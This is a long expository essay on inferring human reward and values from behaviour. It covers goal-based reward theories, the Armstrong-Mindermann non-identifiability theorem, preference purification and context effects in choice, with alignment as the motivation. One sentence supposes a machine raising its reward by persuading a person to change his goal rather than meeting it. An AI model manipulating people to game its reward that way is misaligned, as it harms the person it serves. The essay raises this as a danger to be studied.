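In a 2019 experiment, Juechems and colleagues asked people to stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Each zoo paid according to whichever animal was scarcer, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. People's choices depended about equally on how many of each animal were on offer and on which one they had fewer of, as the theory predicts. But the payment rule rewarded balance, so someone who cared only about money would have chosen in much the same way. Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary because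 both animals were converted into money.

Juechems and Summerfield also accept that setpoints can't explain everything. Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value, and people take an extra bite of dessert when they are full. It is harder to explain where goals come from. In standard reinforcement learning, a person chooses a goal because of the reward it will bring, but if reward is progress towards a goal, that explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that more complex goals may develop from simple needs, and that people pick up others from friends and advertising. They admit that they don't know how people set goals and think the process is probably somewhat arbitrary.

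### Goals and the rest of the decision

A goal can affect what people notice and which actions they consider, as well as what they find rewarding. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) describe two skiers at the top of the same slope, one looking for a friend and the other racing in a slalom. They notice different things and consider different moves, because only the racer has to pass the gates in the right direction. A fast time is rewarding only to the racer. In reinforcement learning terms, the two skiers have different states, actions and rewards, even though the slope is the same. Molinaro and Collins therefore define reward as a signal of how well someone is doing with respect to her current goal.

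Some of the evidence Molinaro and Collins review fits the first view equally well. In one study, people imagined that they had to anchor a boat or start a fire, and they chose objects according to their usefulness for the task, as any theory of planning would predict. Runners' satisfaction after a marathon is stronger evidence for the second view because it depends on the time they had aimed for, so the same finishing time can please one runner and disappoint another. But runners choose their own targets, and those who aim high may differ in other ways. A cleaner test is to give people a goal and see whether they then learn from an outcome that meant nothing to them before. Molinaro and Collins cite experiments in which people do learn from such outcomes.

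Molinaro and Collins treat choosing a goal as itself a decision. People may value a goal because it has been rewarding before, because they expect it to be, or because they see others pursuing it. This account is also circular, since success at a goal makes a person more likely to choose it again. Molinaro and Collins think this circularity may be real and may help explain habits and addiction. They also note that people usually choose their goals privately, so researchers cannot observe the choice.

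### An agent that chooses its own goal

In *Subjective functions* (December 2025), the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman proposed a mathematical account of how an agent picks its goals. He describes two linked decision problems. In the lower one, the agent pursues a given goal g and receives a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 anywhere else. In the upper one, the agent chooses g using a "subjective function", which scores possible goals in a way that depends on the agent's internal state, including what it has learned so far.

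If the agent simply chose the goal with the highest value, it would pick the nearest easy one again and again. Gershman instead proposes that it seeks goals at which it will do better than it expects. Let V̂ be the agent's current estimate of value. Its reward prediction error at step t is

δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ),

which is positive when things turn out better than expected. The score for a goal is the expected sum δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …. Nearly all the estimates in this sum cancel. The first error contains +γV̂(s₁), for example, and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γV̂(s₁). If the estimates stay fixed while the agent adds up the errors, what remains is

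U = V − V̂,

the value the agent will actually obtain minus the value it expected.

Suppose a beginner could solve a puzzle in three moves, and solving it ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the true value of trying is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If she expects only 0.30, the puzzle scores 0.73 − 0.30 = 0.43 and attracts her. After enough practice, her estimate reaches 0.73, the score falls to zero and she loses interest. A puzzle she could never solve has a true value of zero, so it scores zero at best. Gershman also describes a version that mixes this score with ordinary value, so a mastered goal keeps some appeal.

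Gershman connects the idea to experiments by the psychologists Chu and Schulz on children aged four and five. The children entered a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump for them. Most of those told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to play tended to jump for a high one. Gershman thinks both groups were efficient but the second had chosen a different goal. An observer who assumed that all the children wanted pencils for as little effort as possible would conclude that the second group had made mistakes. A defender of fixed reward could answer Gershman that children always enjoy jumping and that the instruction to fetch a pencil gave the first group a reason not to bother.

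Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. He leaves it to future experiments to test whether the framework can quantitatively predict which goals people choose.

### Adding the goal to the state

The main reply to all these theories is that a goal can be treated as part of a person's situation. We can write the commuter's reward as a single function r(s, g), where g is her current goal. Adopting the goal of beating her record is then an action that changes g, while r stays the same. The same method works for setpoints. Gershman concedes that any model of his kind can be rewritten as a "flat" one with a larger set of states.

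The reply draws on Rich Sutton and Michael Littman's reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this is true only of goals that meet certain formal conditions, so the reply covers many goals but perhaps not all.

Juechems and Summerfield object that it is hard to regard moods and moral attitudes as features of the external environment. Their objection concerns where to draw the boundary between a person and their environment, and the mathematics works wherever we draw it. Gershman defends the two-level version on the grounds that it saves the agent effort. With 100 situations and 20 possible goals, an agent using the flat model has to plan over 2,000 combinations, while an agent that has settled on a goal has to plan over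 only 100. But the agent may then keep pursuing a poor goal, as people often do in experiments on goal commitment.

An observer gets no such saving. She sees the situation and the action but not the goal, so the choice probabilities she measures are an average over goals:

P(a|s) = Σ P(g|s) P(a|s,g).

On some evenings the commuter wants to get home quickly, and on others she wants to finish a chapter without changing trains. Suppose the route that suits her goal that evening has a reward 0.4 higher than the other route, and β = 5. She then takes the faster route on 88% of evenings when she is in a hurry and 12% of evenings when she is reading. If the two kinds of evening are equally common, the observer sees a 50% split and infers that she is indifferent between the routes, although she has a clear preference every evening. If she is in a hurry four evenings in five, she takes the faster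 route on 73% of evenings, and the observer infers a reward gap of 0.2, half the true one.

If goals lasted for days, several evenings in a row on the direct train would suggest that the commuter wanted to read that week. But Laidlaw and Dragan's model, in which people repeat their mistakes, predicts similar runs with no change of goal. If the observer can assume any goal that fits, such as that the commuter just wanted to take the direct train on Tuesday, she can explain any record of journeys, but this won't help her predict them. She needs to know which goals are possible and how people move between them, which means asking people about their goals or running experiments that assign goals to people.

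A machine that acted on r(s, g) could also raise the reward by changing the goal. It might raise the fox's reward equally well by fetching the grapes or by persuading him that they were never worth having. Gershman considers a similar danger, that an agent free to choose its own reward would make every state rewarding. His measure discourages this because the agent would come to expect the reward, and its score would then fall to zero.

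*AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a conference poster from 2021, raises the possibility that no single reward function describes a person. People probably learn values through several systems in the brain, and each system may use a different function. If Juechems and Summerfield are right, a person may have no reward function at all.

### Reward signals as evidence

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx agrees that fixed, inborn rewards can't explain human motivation, but he thinks goals are the wrong replacement. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk he gave in May 2026, he observes that theorists expect reward to be both a signal simple enough for the brain to learn from and what the person is ultimately trying to get.

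Nativists identify reward with inborn signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury. These signals are well suited to the first job. But if they were also our aim, science and love would only be ways to get more of them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. People treat such behaviour as pathological and can resist it on reflection.

On the goal-based view, reward is the satisfaction of goals that a person has acquired. De Font-Reaulx first objects that this leads to a regress, because acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs an aim, which the goal was supposed to provide. He also objects that proving a theorem and tasting sugar play very different roles in the mind, so it is odd to call both reward.

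On his view, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and the mind tries to get as much as it can of that quantity rather than of the signals themselves. He compares this with vision, where signals from the retina help us judge an object's distance, although the distance is not itself a signal. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, he writes that rational agents do not determine an option's value any more than they determine its weight. He does not claim that basic value exists outside the mind. We can understand the psychology of a man who devotes his life to holiness even if nothing in the world is holy.

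In the mathematical version, an unknown parameter θ (unrelated to the θ in the setpoint formula) determines the basic value of every outcome. The person updates her beliefs about θ with each reward signal. Her estimates converge on the truth if her model of the world is sound and the signals are not systematically misleading. If healthy eating has basic value but the signal tracks sugar, her estimates never converge on the truth. Information can also change her estimates without a new signal. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

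If signals are evidence, people should be able to discount them. A 2024 forum post, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, gives the example of someone who enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, then learns that it is made of ant larvae and feels disgusted. The disgust could come from an inborn aversion to insects or from her real values. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 30% chance that she does not truly value the dish and, independently, a 50% chance that she has the aversion. Either would be enough to disgust her. Feeling disgust raises the 30% to 46%. If she then becomes certain that she has the aversion, the figure drops back to 30%, because the aversion is enough to explain the disgust.

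Readers of the post raised two objections. One reader argued that people's values change as they grow up, and that there is no need to suppose a deeper value was there all along. Another considered someone who loves singing except when she is ill. We could say that illness distorts her reward signal or that she values singing while healthy, and nothing settles which description is right. This is the same as adding a goal to the state, and it again lets either side explain the same behaviour.

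The regress objection is strong against Juechems and Summerfield, who admit that they cannot explain where goals come from. It is weaker against Gershman, because his agent chooses goals in order to do better than expected. But that aim stays the same whatever goal the agent adopts, so his theory also contains something fixed, one level above the goals. To an observer, the person in de Font-Reaulx's account resembles the learner in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, who has a constant reward and improving estimates of it. Unlike that learner, though, the person may be misled by her signals indefinitely.

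### How an experiment could separate the theories

Imagine that people collect blue and yellow tokens, each worth 5p. A coin toss, which everyone sees, gives each person the goal of collecting ten tokens of one colour. They get no extra pay for finishing. At several points the experimenter measures how much each person would pay for another blue token.

If people have a fixed reward for money and make errors, a blue token is worth 5p to them whatever their goal. Some may overpay through carelessness, but giving people time to think should reduce the difference between the groups. If the setpoint theory is right, people with the blue goal should pay extra for each blue token up to the tenth, and then stop paying extra. If Gershman's theory is right, how much extra they pay should depend on how well they are doing compared with what they expected. That amount should fade with practice, even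 before they reach ten tokens, and people who can choose a new goal should prefer one at which they are still improving.

De Font-Reaulx's theory implies that the coin toss should make no difference by itself, because it carries no information about what the tokens are worth. But suppose cheerful music plays whenever a blue token arrives. People might take the pleasant feeling as evidence that blue tokens are valuable and pay more for them. Telling them that the music caused the feeling should then bring the price back down. The setpoint formula does not predict this drop, because the explanation changes neither their holdings nor their targets.

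A model with the goal added to the state could fit any of these results. It makes a prediction only if the researcher specifies in advance how r depends on g. For instance, someone who believes in fixed reward might propose that people have a lasting taste for finishing what they start. That would explain extra payments that stop at the tenth token, but an observer would still have to find out what each person was trying to finish to use it outside the laboratory.

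## The third view: behaviour alone cannot show what a person values

On the third view, observing more of a person's behaviour will not reveal their reward, because different combinations of reward and human model can produce the same actions. Researchers who hold either of the first two views can still hope that enough data and a good enough human model would reveal it. The case for the third view is partly a mathematical theorem and partly an argument that even a complete psychology would not tell us which of a person's choices are mistakes.

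### The Armstrong-Mindermann theorem

Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. The obvious explanation is that she prefers tea and chooses what she prefers, but she would make the same choices if she hated tea and always chose what she liked least, or if she had no preference and took tea out of habit.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalised this problem. Like Shah and colleagues, they divide behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, but they let the planner be any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Every human model is a planner in this sense. They also assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy π and can predict everything she does, so the problem cannot be a shortage of data. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

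The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Three of the compatible pairs for the tea drinker lead to different advice:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful machine should serve |
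|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes the drink with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

Adding more drinks to the menu would not distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser. If hot chocolate is worth 0.5 to the maximiser and −0.5 to the minimiser, both will choose it over coffee and choose tea over it.

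*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, also shows how badly a machine could do as a result. Suppose one drink is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the machine doesn't know which is which. If it always serves tea and she hates tea, it loses 2 per drink compared with the best choice, which is the most it could lose. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average, whichever drink she prefers. In any environment, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

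Almost everyone believes that people do not set out to get what they hate, but observers bring that belief to the data. Evans and colleagues could infer preferences from walks to lunch because they considered only six kinds of planner, all of which try to get what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann do not criticise this restriction, since nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without one like it. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

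Mindermann and Armstrong call the extra beliefs normative assumptions. These concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong tested whether this preference rules out the minimiser, which sounds contrived. They measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

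Applying a planner to a compatible reward produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. All three pairs in the table are close to this minimum complexity. A programmer can describe the creature of habit by copying out the policy and adding an instruction to follow it whatever the reward. She can describe the maximiser by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. Applied to a whole life, this reward describes someone who wants to do everything she does, including smoking every cigarette and missing every train she misses.

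A believable explanation must also specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account must separate that effect from what the chocolate was worth to each person. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change her mind when someone words the question differently. Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but do not prove, that a believable pair contains information that is not in the policy and is therefore more complex than the pairs in the table.

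Simplicity has a second weakness that doesn't depend on that step. If we reverse both parts of the believable pair, so that every reward changes sign and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by only two minus signs. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes what someone wants from its opposite. Which version is shorter can depend on the programming language, since one language may have a brief command for "maximise" and another for "minimise". We could design a language that gives the correct pair the shortest description, but we would need to know the correct pair first.

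### What stays ambiguous when the human model is right

Now suppose the observer does know the planner. The commuter is Boltzmann-rational, and the observer knows β. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly what her behaviour still cannot show about her values.

One remaining ambiguity is called potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. For example, let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 3 at the station where the commuter changes trains and 0 everywhere else. She now gets a bonus of 2.7 for arriving there and a penalty of 3 for leaving at the next step. When she decides whether to go, the penalty is one step further off than the bonus, so it counts for 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the two cancel. In general, the added terms change the total reward from state s onwards by −Φ(s), whatever she does. Every Q in that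 state moves by the same amount, and Boltzmann choices depend only on the differences. The observer can't tell whether she loves reaching the station and hates leaving it, or doesn't care about it at all.

The other ambiguity arises when an action's result is uncertain. The commuter makes her connection four evenings in five. If we add 1 to her reward for making it and subtract 4 from her reward for missing it, the average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so she behaves as before. Skalse and Abate prove that these are the only two ambiguities under Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy if the observer knows β or α. Otherwise, the observer cannot determine the scale of the reward either, as with options A and B. Optimal behaviour usually reveals even less about the reward, since it shows only which actions are best.

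These ambiguities don't matter while the machine uses the reward in the setting where it was learned, because all the remaining reward functions rank policies in the same order. They can matter when circumstances change. Suppose the connection becomes less reliable and she misses it three evenings in ten. The route with the change now takes 39 minutes on average, still a minute less than the direct train. But the altered reward function adds 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 to that route, which is equivalent to another five minutes of travel. A machine that had learned this function would therefore choose the direct train for her.

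Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the environment can have this effect. Two reward functions can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's measure allows. Changing the discount factor can do the same, except where actions don't affect what happens next. These are worst cases, and an algorithm may happen to learn a better function. More varied data can also help. An observer who watched the commuter under both timetables could rule out the altered reward, but not the tea minimiser, which would fit her behaviour under any timetable.

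### Which departures are mistakes?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that psychologists could work out what people value just by finding out how people choose. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers the general problem wide open, even though the observer has all the behavioural data there could be.

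The table already includes what she would say if asked, so interviewing her adds nothing to it. We still have to decide when to believe her. Brain measurements would add information, but we would have to assume which signals represent value.

Christiano argues mainly that predictive accuracy is the wrong standard. A perfect model of the commuter predicts that she takes the slower train on 12% of evenings, and a machine that copied the model would do the same. To do better than she does, the machine must know which of her choices to disregard. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which accuracy is misleading. Someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time, and a model that includes the goal could do worse if it gets a few details wrong. They also imagine a pilot who hits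 back by reflex when someone attacks him. Labelling the blow as an action in software already involves a judgement about whether it reflects his values.

The problem is less serious in narrow tasks. Christiano accepts that people driving from one place to another are close enough to rational for a simple error model to work. He doubts the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

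Economists face the same problem when they try to judge which policies make people better off. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment on coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and said whether they would sell it back at various prices. Others chose, at each of those prices, between a mug and the money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Psychologists can explain the gap, since losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

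Many behavioural economists respond with what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. One method, designed for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, is very close to IRL. The doctor fits a psychological model to the patient's earlier survey answers, including how strongly the patient weighs losses and distorts probabilities. She then resets those two biases to the values a perfectly rational person would have, and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment. The data determine the size of each bias, but the method's designers decided to count them as biases, and a patient who gives extra weight to losses might just care more about losses.

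Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, Joe takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. With perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control, he would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts might not settle which is better overall. If they didn't, he would break no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed ranking, this idealised Joe would have to make one up, and we would have no reason to attribute it to the ordinary Joe.

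Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff. These tariffs can be ranked objectively, unlike cake and fruit.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purification aims only for attitudes that fit together, it doesn't need an inner agent to do the reasoning. This answers the psychological objection, but a student would be consistent if she valued the mug at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both, so something besides consistency is needed to choose between the two values.

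### Values that do not fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether a single ranking exists. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, beauty and health, and that these values can't always be traded off against one another. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If she did consider them equally good, adding £10 to one option should decide her choice, and it probably wouldn't.

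A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, so any two options must be either ranked or tied. If she wavered between the countries and chose each half the time, a Boltzmann model would assign the two equal value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling the choice in three stages. She evaluates each option by several standards, combines the results where she can, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked.

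Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reply to the Armstrong-Mindermann theorem. An observer could assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This idea, called resource rationality, also underlies Ortega and Braun's account of noise. Finding the worst drink takes at least as much thought as finding the best, so limited thinking gives no reason to expect someone to aim for the worst. Under this assumption, the observer would also give more weight to choices that people make after longer deliberation. The assumption seems a good way to exclude strange planners, but it is not a counterexample to the theorem because it is itself normative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see that as part of its appeal, because it treats people as trying to act for good reasons. We still couldn't use it to work out what to serve Joe, because he has already had all the time he needs.

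Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more broadly that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would agree on, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. An AI assistant, for example, would aim to meet the standards for a good assistant. It would still need to know a lot about what its user wants. They also accept that learning a reward can work in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

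### Inferring some values from others

People also have many values that they never get a chance to show in their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one, and he infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

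His proposal is to let machines make the same kind of inference. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that the person expects o to make to another thing she cares about, xᵢ. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She thinks that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. If she learned that she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. A standard IRL system that saw her get the vaccine might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and expect her to want it even when she was immune.

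This could greatly extend what a machine learns from a few known values, but the theorem still applies. If we reverse the signs of all the basic values, the formula reverses the sign of every value derived from them. Miriam the minimiser, who gives flu a value of +100 and vaccination −6, would still get the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx assumes that people pursue what they value and treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem.

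The machine would also have to know what Miriam believes. If someone values smoking only because she wrongly thinks it harmless, De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should help her smoke or act on what she would want if she knew the facts. Even a perfect understanding of her psychology would not tell the machine which to do.

### Paying people a known reward

Experimenters can also set the reward themselves by paying people for each choice, and estimate the planner from how people respond. They can then use that planner to infer rewards in everyday life. The theorem as stated does not rule this out, because it concerns learning the planner and the reward together from a single record of behaviour. Shah and colleagues used the same approach when they learned a simulated person's planner from tasks with known rewards.

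The method assumes, first, that a person in the laboratory cares about the payment in proportion to its amount, and not about finishing quickly, pleasing the experimenter or beating her last score. If she has adopted the goal of collecting ten blue tokens, as the second view allows, her extra effort to get the tenth will look like a mistake in trying to earn money.

It also assumes that she uses the same planner for rewards other than those she was paid in the experiment. A planner p is a rule that specifies behaviour for every possible reward function. If the experimenter sets rewards R₁ to Rₙ, the data show only p(R₁) to p(Rₙ). To interpret her choice of drinks at home, we need to know the planner's output for a reward that is not on that list, in a place where she may be more tired or less attentive.

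Suppose that in the laboratory she picks the better of two options 88% of the time when they differ by 10p. Since β × 10 ≈ 2, her β is about 0.2 per penny. At home she picks tea over coffee 88% of the time, and the laboratory data are consistent with three explanations. If her β is still 0.2, tea is worth 10p more to her than coffee. If she attends half as closely to drinks as to money, so that β is 0.1, tea is worth 20p more. If she takes tea out of habit, she may value the two equally.

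Her choices also fit a planner that maximises money and minimises everything else. We can reasonably reject that planner, as we reject the idea that gravity works differently in rooms nobody has visited. But we could test the idea about gravity by visiting a room and dropping something. We can't check her choices at home in the same way, because there is no independent record of how much she likes tea.

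Experimenters can, however, check how well the planner carries over between tasks where they know the reward. They can estimate it from her choices under one set of payments and use it to predict her choices under another, or test it on tasks with an uncontroversial right answer, such as finding the cheapest of several identical tariffs. Accurate predictions would make it more plausible that the planner also applies to her choice of tea. If the planner changed from one paid task to the next, there would be little reason to trust it to explain her choices at home.

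## Do human errors have the form the models assume?

Some predictions of Boltzmann rationality hold whatever a person's reward is, so an experimenter can test them without knowing what the person values. The best-known of these predictions concerns how adding an option affects a person's choices.

### Adding an option should not change the odds

Divide the probability of choosing A by the probability of choosing B. The Boltzmann formula has the same sum under both, so the sum cancels:

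P(A)/P(B) = exp(βQ(A)) / exp(βQ(B)) = exp(β(Q(A) − Q(B))).

A third option, C, does not appear, so offering it should leave these odds unchanged. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In the standard counterexample to the Boltzmann formula, a traveller drives to work half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. All three options now have the same value, so the formula predicts that she will use each for a third of her journeys. But the new bus gives her no reason to drive less, so we would expect her to drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. An observer who fitted the formula to those shares, with β = 1, would infer that she values the car ln 2, about 0.69, more than either bus. From her choices before the blue bus was added, the same observer would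 have inferred no difference.

This failure comes from the model's assumption about noise, and changing that assumption fixes it. In Rust's model, the hidden influences on each option are independent. But if the traveller dislikes buses today because she has a cold, both buses become less appealing by the same amount. Once the model lets the two buses share their hidden influences, it predicts a half for the other option and a quarter for each bus, with no change to her reward.

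Even if the options share noise, a noise model can't fit every pattern of choices. Suppose that the total value of each option to a person today, hidden influences included, does not depend on what else is on offer. If she picks A from A, B and C, then A has the highest total of the three, so she would also have picked it from A and B alone. Adding C can therefore never raise A's share of choices, however the noise is distributed. This property, called regularity, also holds for a group of people with different tastes, because it holds for each of them. A rise in A's share is much stronger evidence against a noise model than a change in the odds of choosing A over B.

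### Microwaves, cameras and rectangles

*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) describes an experiment in which students studied five microwave ovens from a catalogue and then chose one from a shorter list. Sixty students chose between a small Emerson and a medium-sized Panasonic, both at 35% off. Another sixty could also choose a large Panasonic at 10% off.

| Oven | Two on offer | Three on offer, if the odds stay the same | Three on offer, observed |
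|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | 57% | 50% | 27% |
| Medium Panasonic | 43% | 37% | 60% |
| Large Panasonic | – | 13% | 13% |

This is the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a similar but less attractive one is also available. The medium Panasonic's share rose, which violates regularity, although with groups of this size the rise was significant only on a one-tailed test. The shift in the odds between the original two ovens is clearer. Among students who chose one of them, the Panasonic's share rose from 43% to 69%.

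In the similarity effect, a milder form of the bus example, a new option takes most of its choices from the existing option it resembles. In the compromise effect, an option gains by becoming the middle one. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which people chose a cheap camera and a mid-priced one about equally often. When other people could also choose an expensive camera, about a quarter took the cheap one, half the mid-priced one and a quarter the expensive one. Neither original camera's share rose, so a noise model could fit these figures. But the expensive camera took all its buyers from the cheap one. If people had fixed rankings, a quarter of them would have to rank the expensive camera first, the cheap one second and the mid-priced one last.

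Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, looked for the same effects in a task that didn't involve preferences. In each of 720 trials, students saw three black rectangles and picked the one with the largest area. In the trials that tested the attraction effect, two rectangles had the same area but different shapes, and the third, the decoy, was a slightly smaller version of one of them. The 53 students tested favoured the rectangle that the decoy resembled (p = 0.012). Another 62 showed the similarity effect (p = 0.006), while the compromise effect among a further 63 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). At least some context effects therefore seem to arise when people compare options, and don't require a change in what people want.

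These effects are real but often small. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the favoured option 52% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no effect. Individuals ranged from 38% to 68%, and two of the seven who differed significantly from 50% showed the reverse effect. *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. All three effects reliably changed the odds of choosing one option over another, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised an option's overall share of choices, so the evidence against independent noise is stronger than the evidence against regularity.

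### Does the brain rescale values?

Neuroscience suggests one way in which options could affect each other. In the visual system, a cell's response to a stimulus depends on the combined activity of its neighbours, as if the brain divided one by the other. Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher proposed in 2013 that the brain treats value in the same way, a process called divisive normalisation. In a simple version, an option with value V produces a signal

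V / (σ + ΣV),

where the sum runs over everything now on offer, σ is a constant, and random noise then disturbs the signal. (People also adjust to the range of rewards they have learned from in the past, which is a separate effect.)

Let σ = 1, and suppose that A is worth 10, B is worth 8 and C is worth 2. The signals for A and B are 0.476 and 0.381, a gap of 0.095. If C is worth 7 instead, the gap shrinks to 0.077, and with the same noise the person confuses A and B more often. If we apply the Boltzmann rule to these signals with β = 20, the person picks A in 87% of choices between A and B when C is worth 2, but in 82% when C is worth 7, even though C is worse than both in each case.

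Louie and colleagues reported this pattern in monkeys and in people. The human participants said how much they would pay for various snacks and then chose from three at a time. They picked the better of the top two less reliably when the third was more valuable. In 2020 Sebastian Gluth and colleagues registered their plans, then repeated the human experiment and ran a new version with eye tracking. They did not find the effect in either experiment, although people looked more at the third snack when it was more valuable.

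Even if the effect is real, this simple version of normalisation can't explain the microwave example. It divides every value by the same number, so it can weaken a preference but never reverse it. A normalisation account of the attraction effect would have to rescale features such as size and price separately.

### Choices over time

Exponential discounting also makes a prediction that noise can't rescue. Compare £100 on day t with £110 a day later. The later sum is better by

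γᵗ(110γ − 100).

Delaying both payments by the same amount shrinks the difference between their discounted values but never changes its sign. Someone who usually takes £100 today over £110 tomorrow should therefore choose the two more equally as both dates move further away, but should never come to prefer the £110.

In a 1995 experiment, Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein offered people real rewards at various delays. Nearly all of them switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both drew closer. Hyperbolic discounting allows such a switch, as it did when Alice reached the doughnut shop.

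Kirby and Herrnstein followed individuals, which matters because a group's majority choice can reverse even when nobody's preference does. Suppose that 60% of a group have a daily discount factor of 0.85, the rest have one of 0.99, and all of them choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 per pound. Offered £100 today or £110 tomorrow, 60% take the £100. When both payments are a month further away, the impatient people still slightly prefer the £100 but choose almost at random, while the patient ones still choose the £110, so only 31% of the group take the £100.

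An individual reversal isn't necessarily an error either. If someone thinks there is a 15% chance that the experimenter will never pay a promised sum, £110 tomorrow is worth £93.50 to her, so she should take the £100 now. If both sums are promised for later, the same doubt applies to each, so she should take the £110.

### Choices under risk

Someone can choose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. She takes the 3, although the gamble averages 3.2. Each extra point may matter less to her than the last. If she values x points at √x, for example, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to her and the certain 3 points are worth 1.73. Or she may treat the 80% chance as if it were 70%, which makes the gamble worth only 2.8 points. The square root describes what she wants, while the distorted probability is a mistake about her chances.

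Dividing both probabilities by four can separate the two explanations. She now chooses between a 25% chance of 3 points and a 20% chance of 4. If getting nothing is worth zero, each option is worth a quarter of what it was, however she values points, so her preference should not change. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, with sums in the thousands, 80% of people took the certain amount, but with the reduced probabilities 65% preferred the larger, less likely prize. Their prospect theory explains the switch with a weighting function π(p), which replaces each probability p with the weight people give it.

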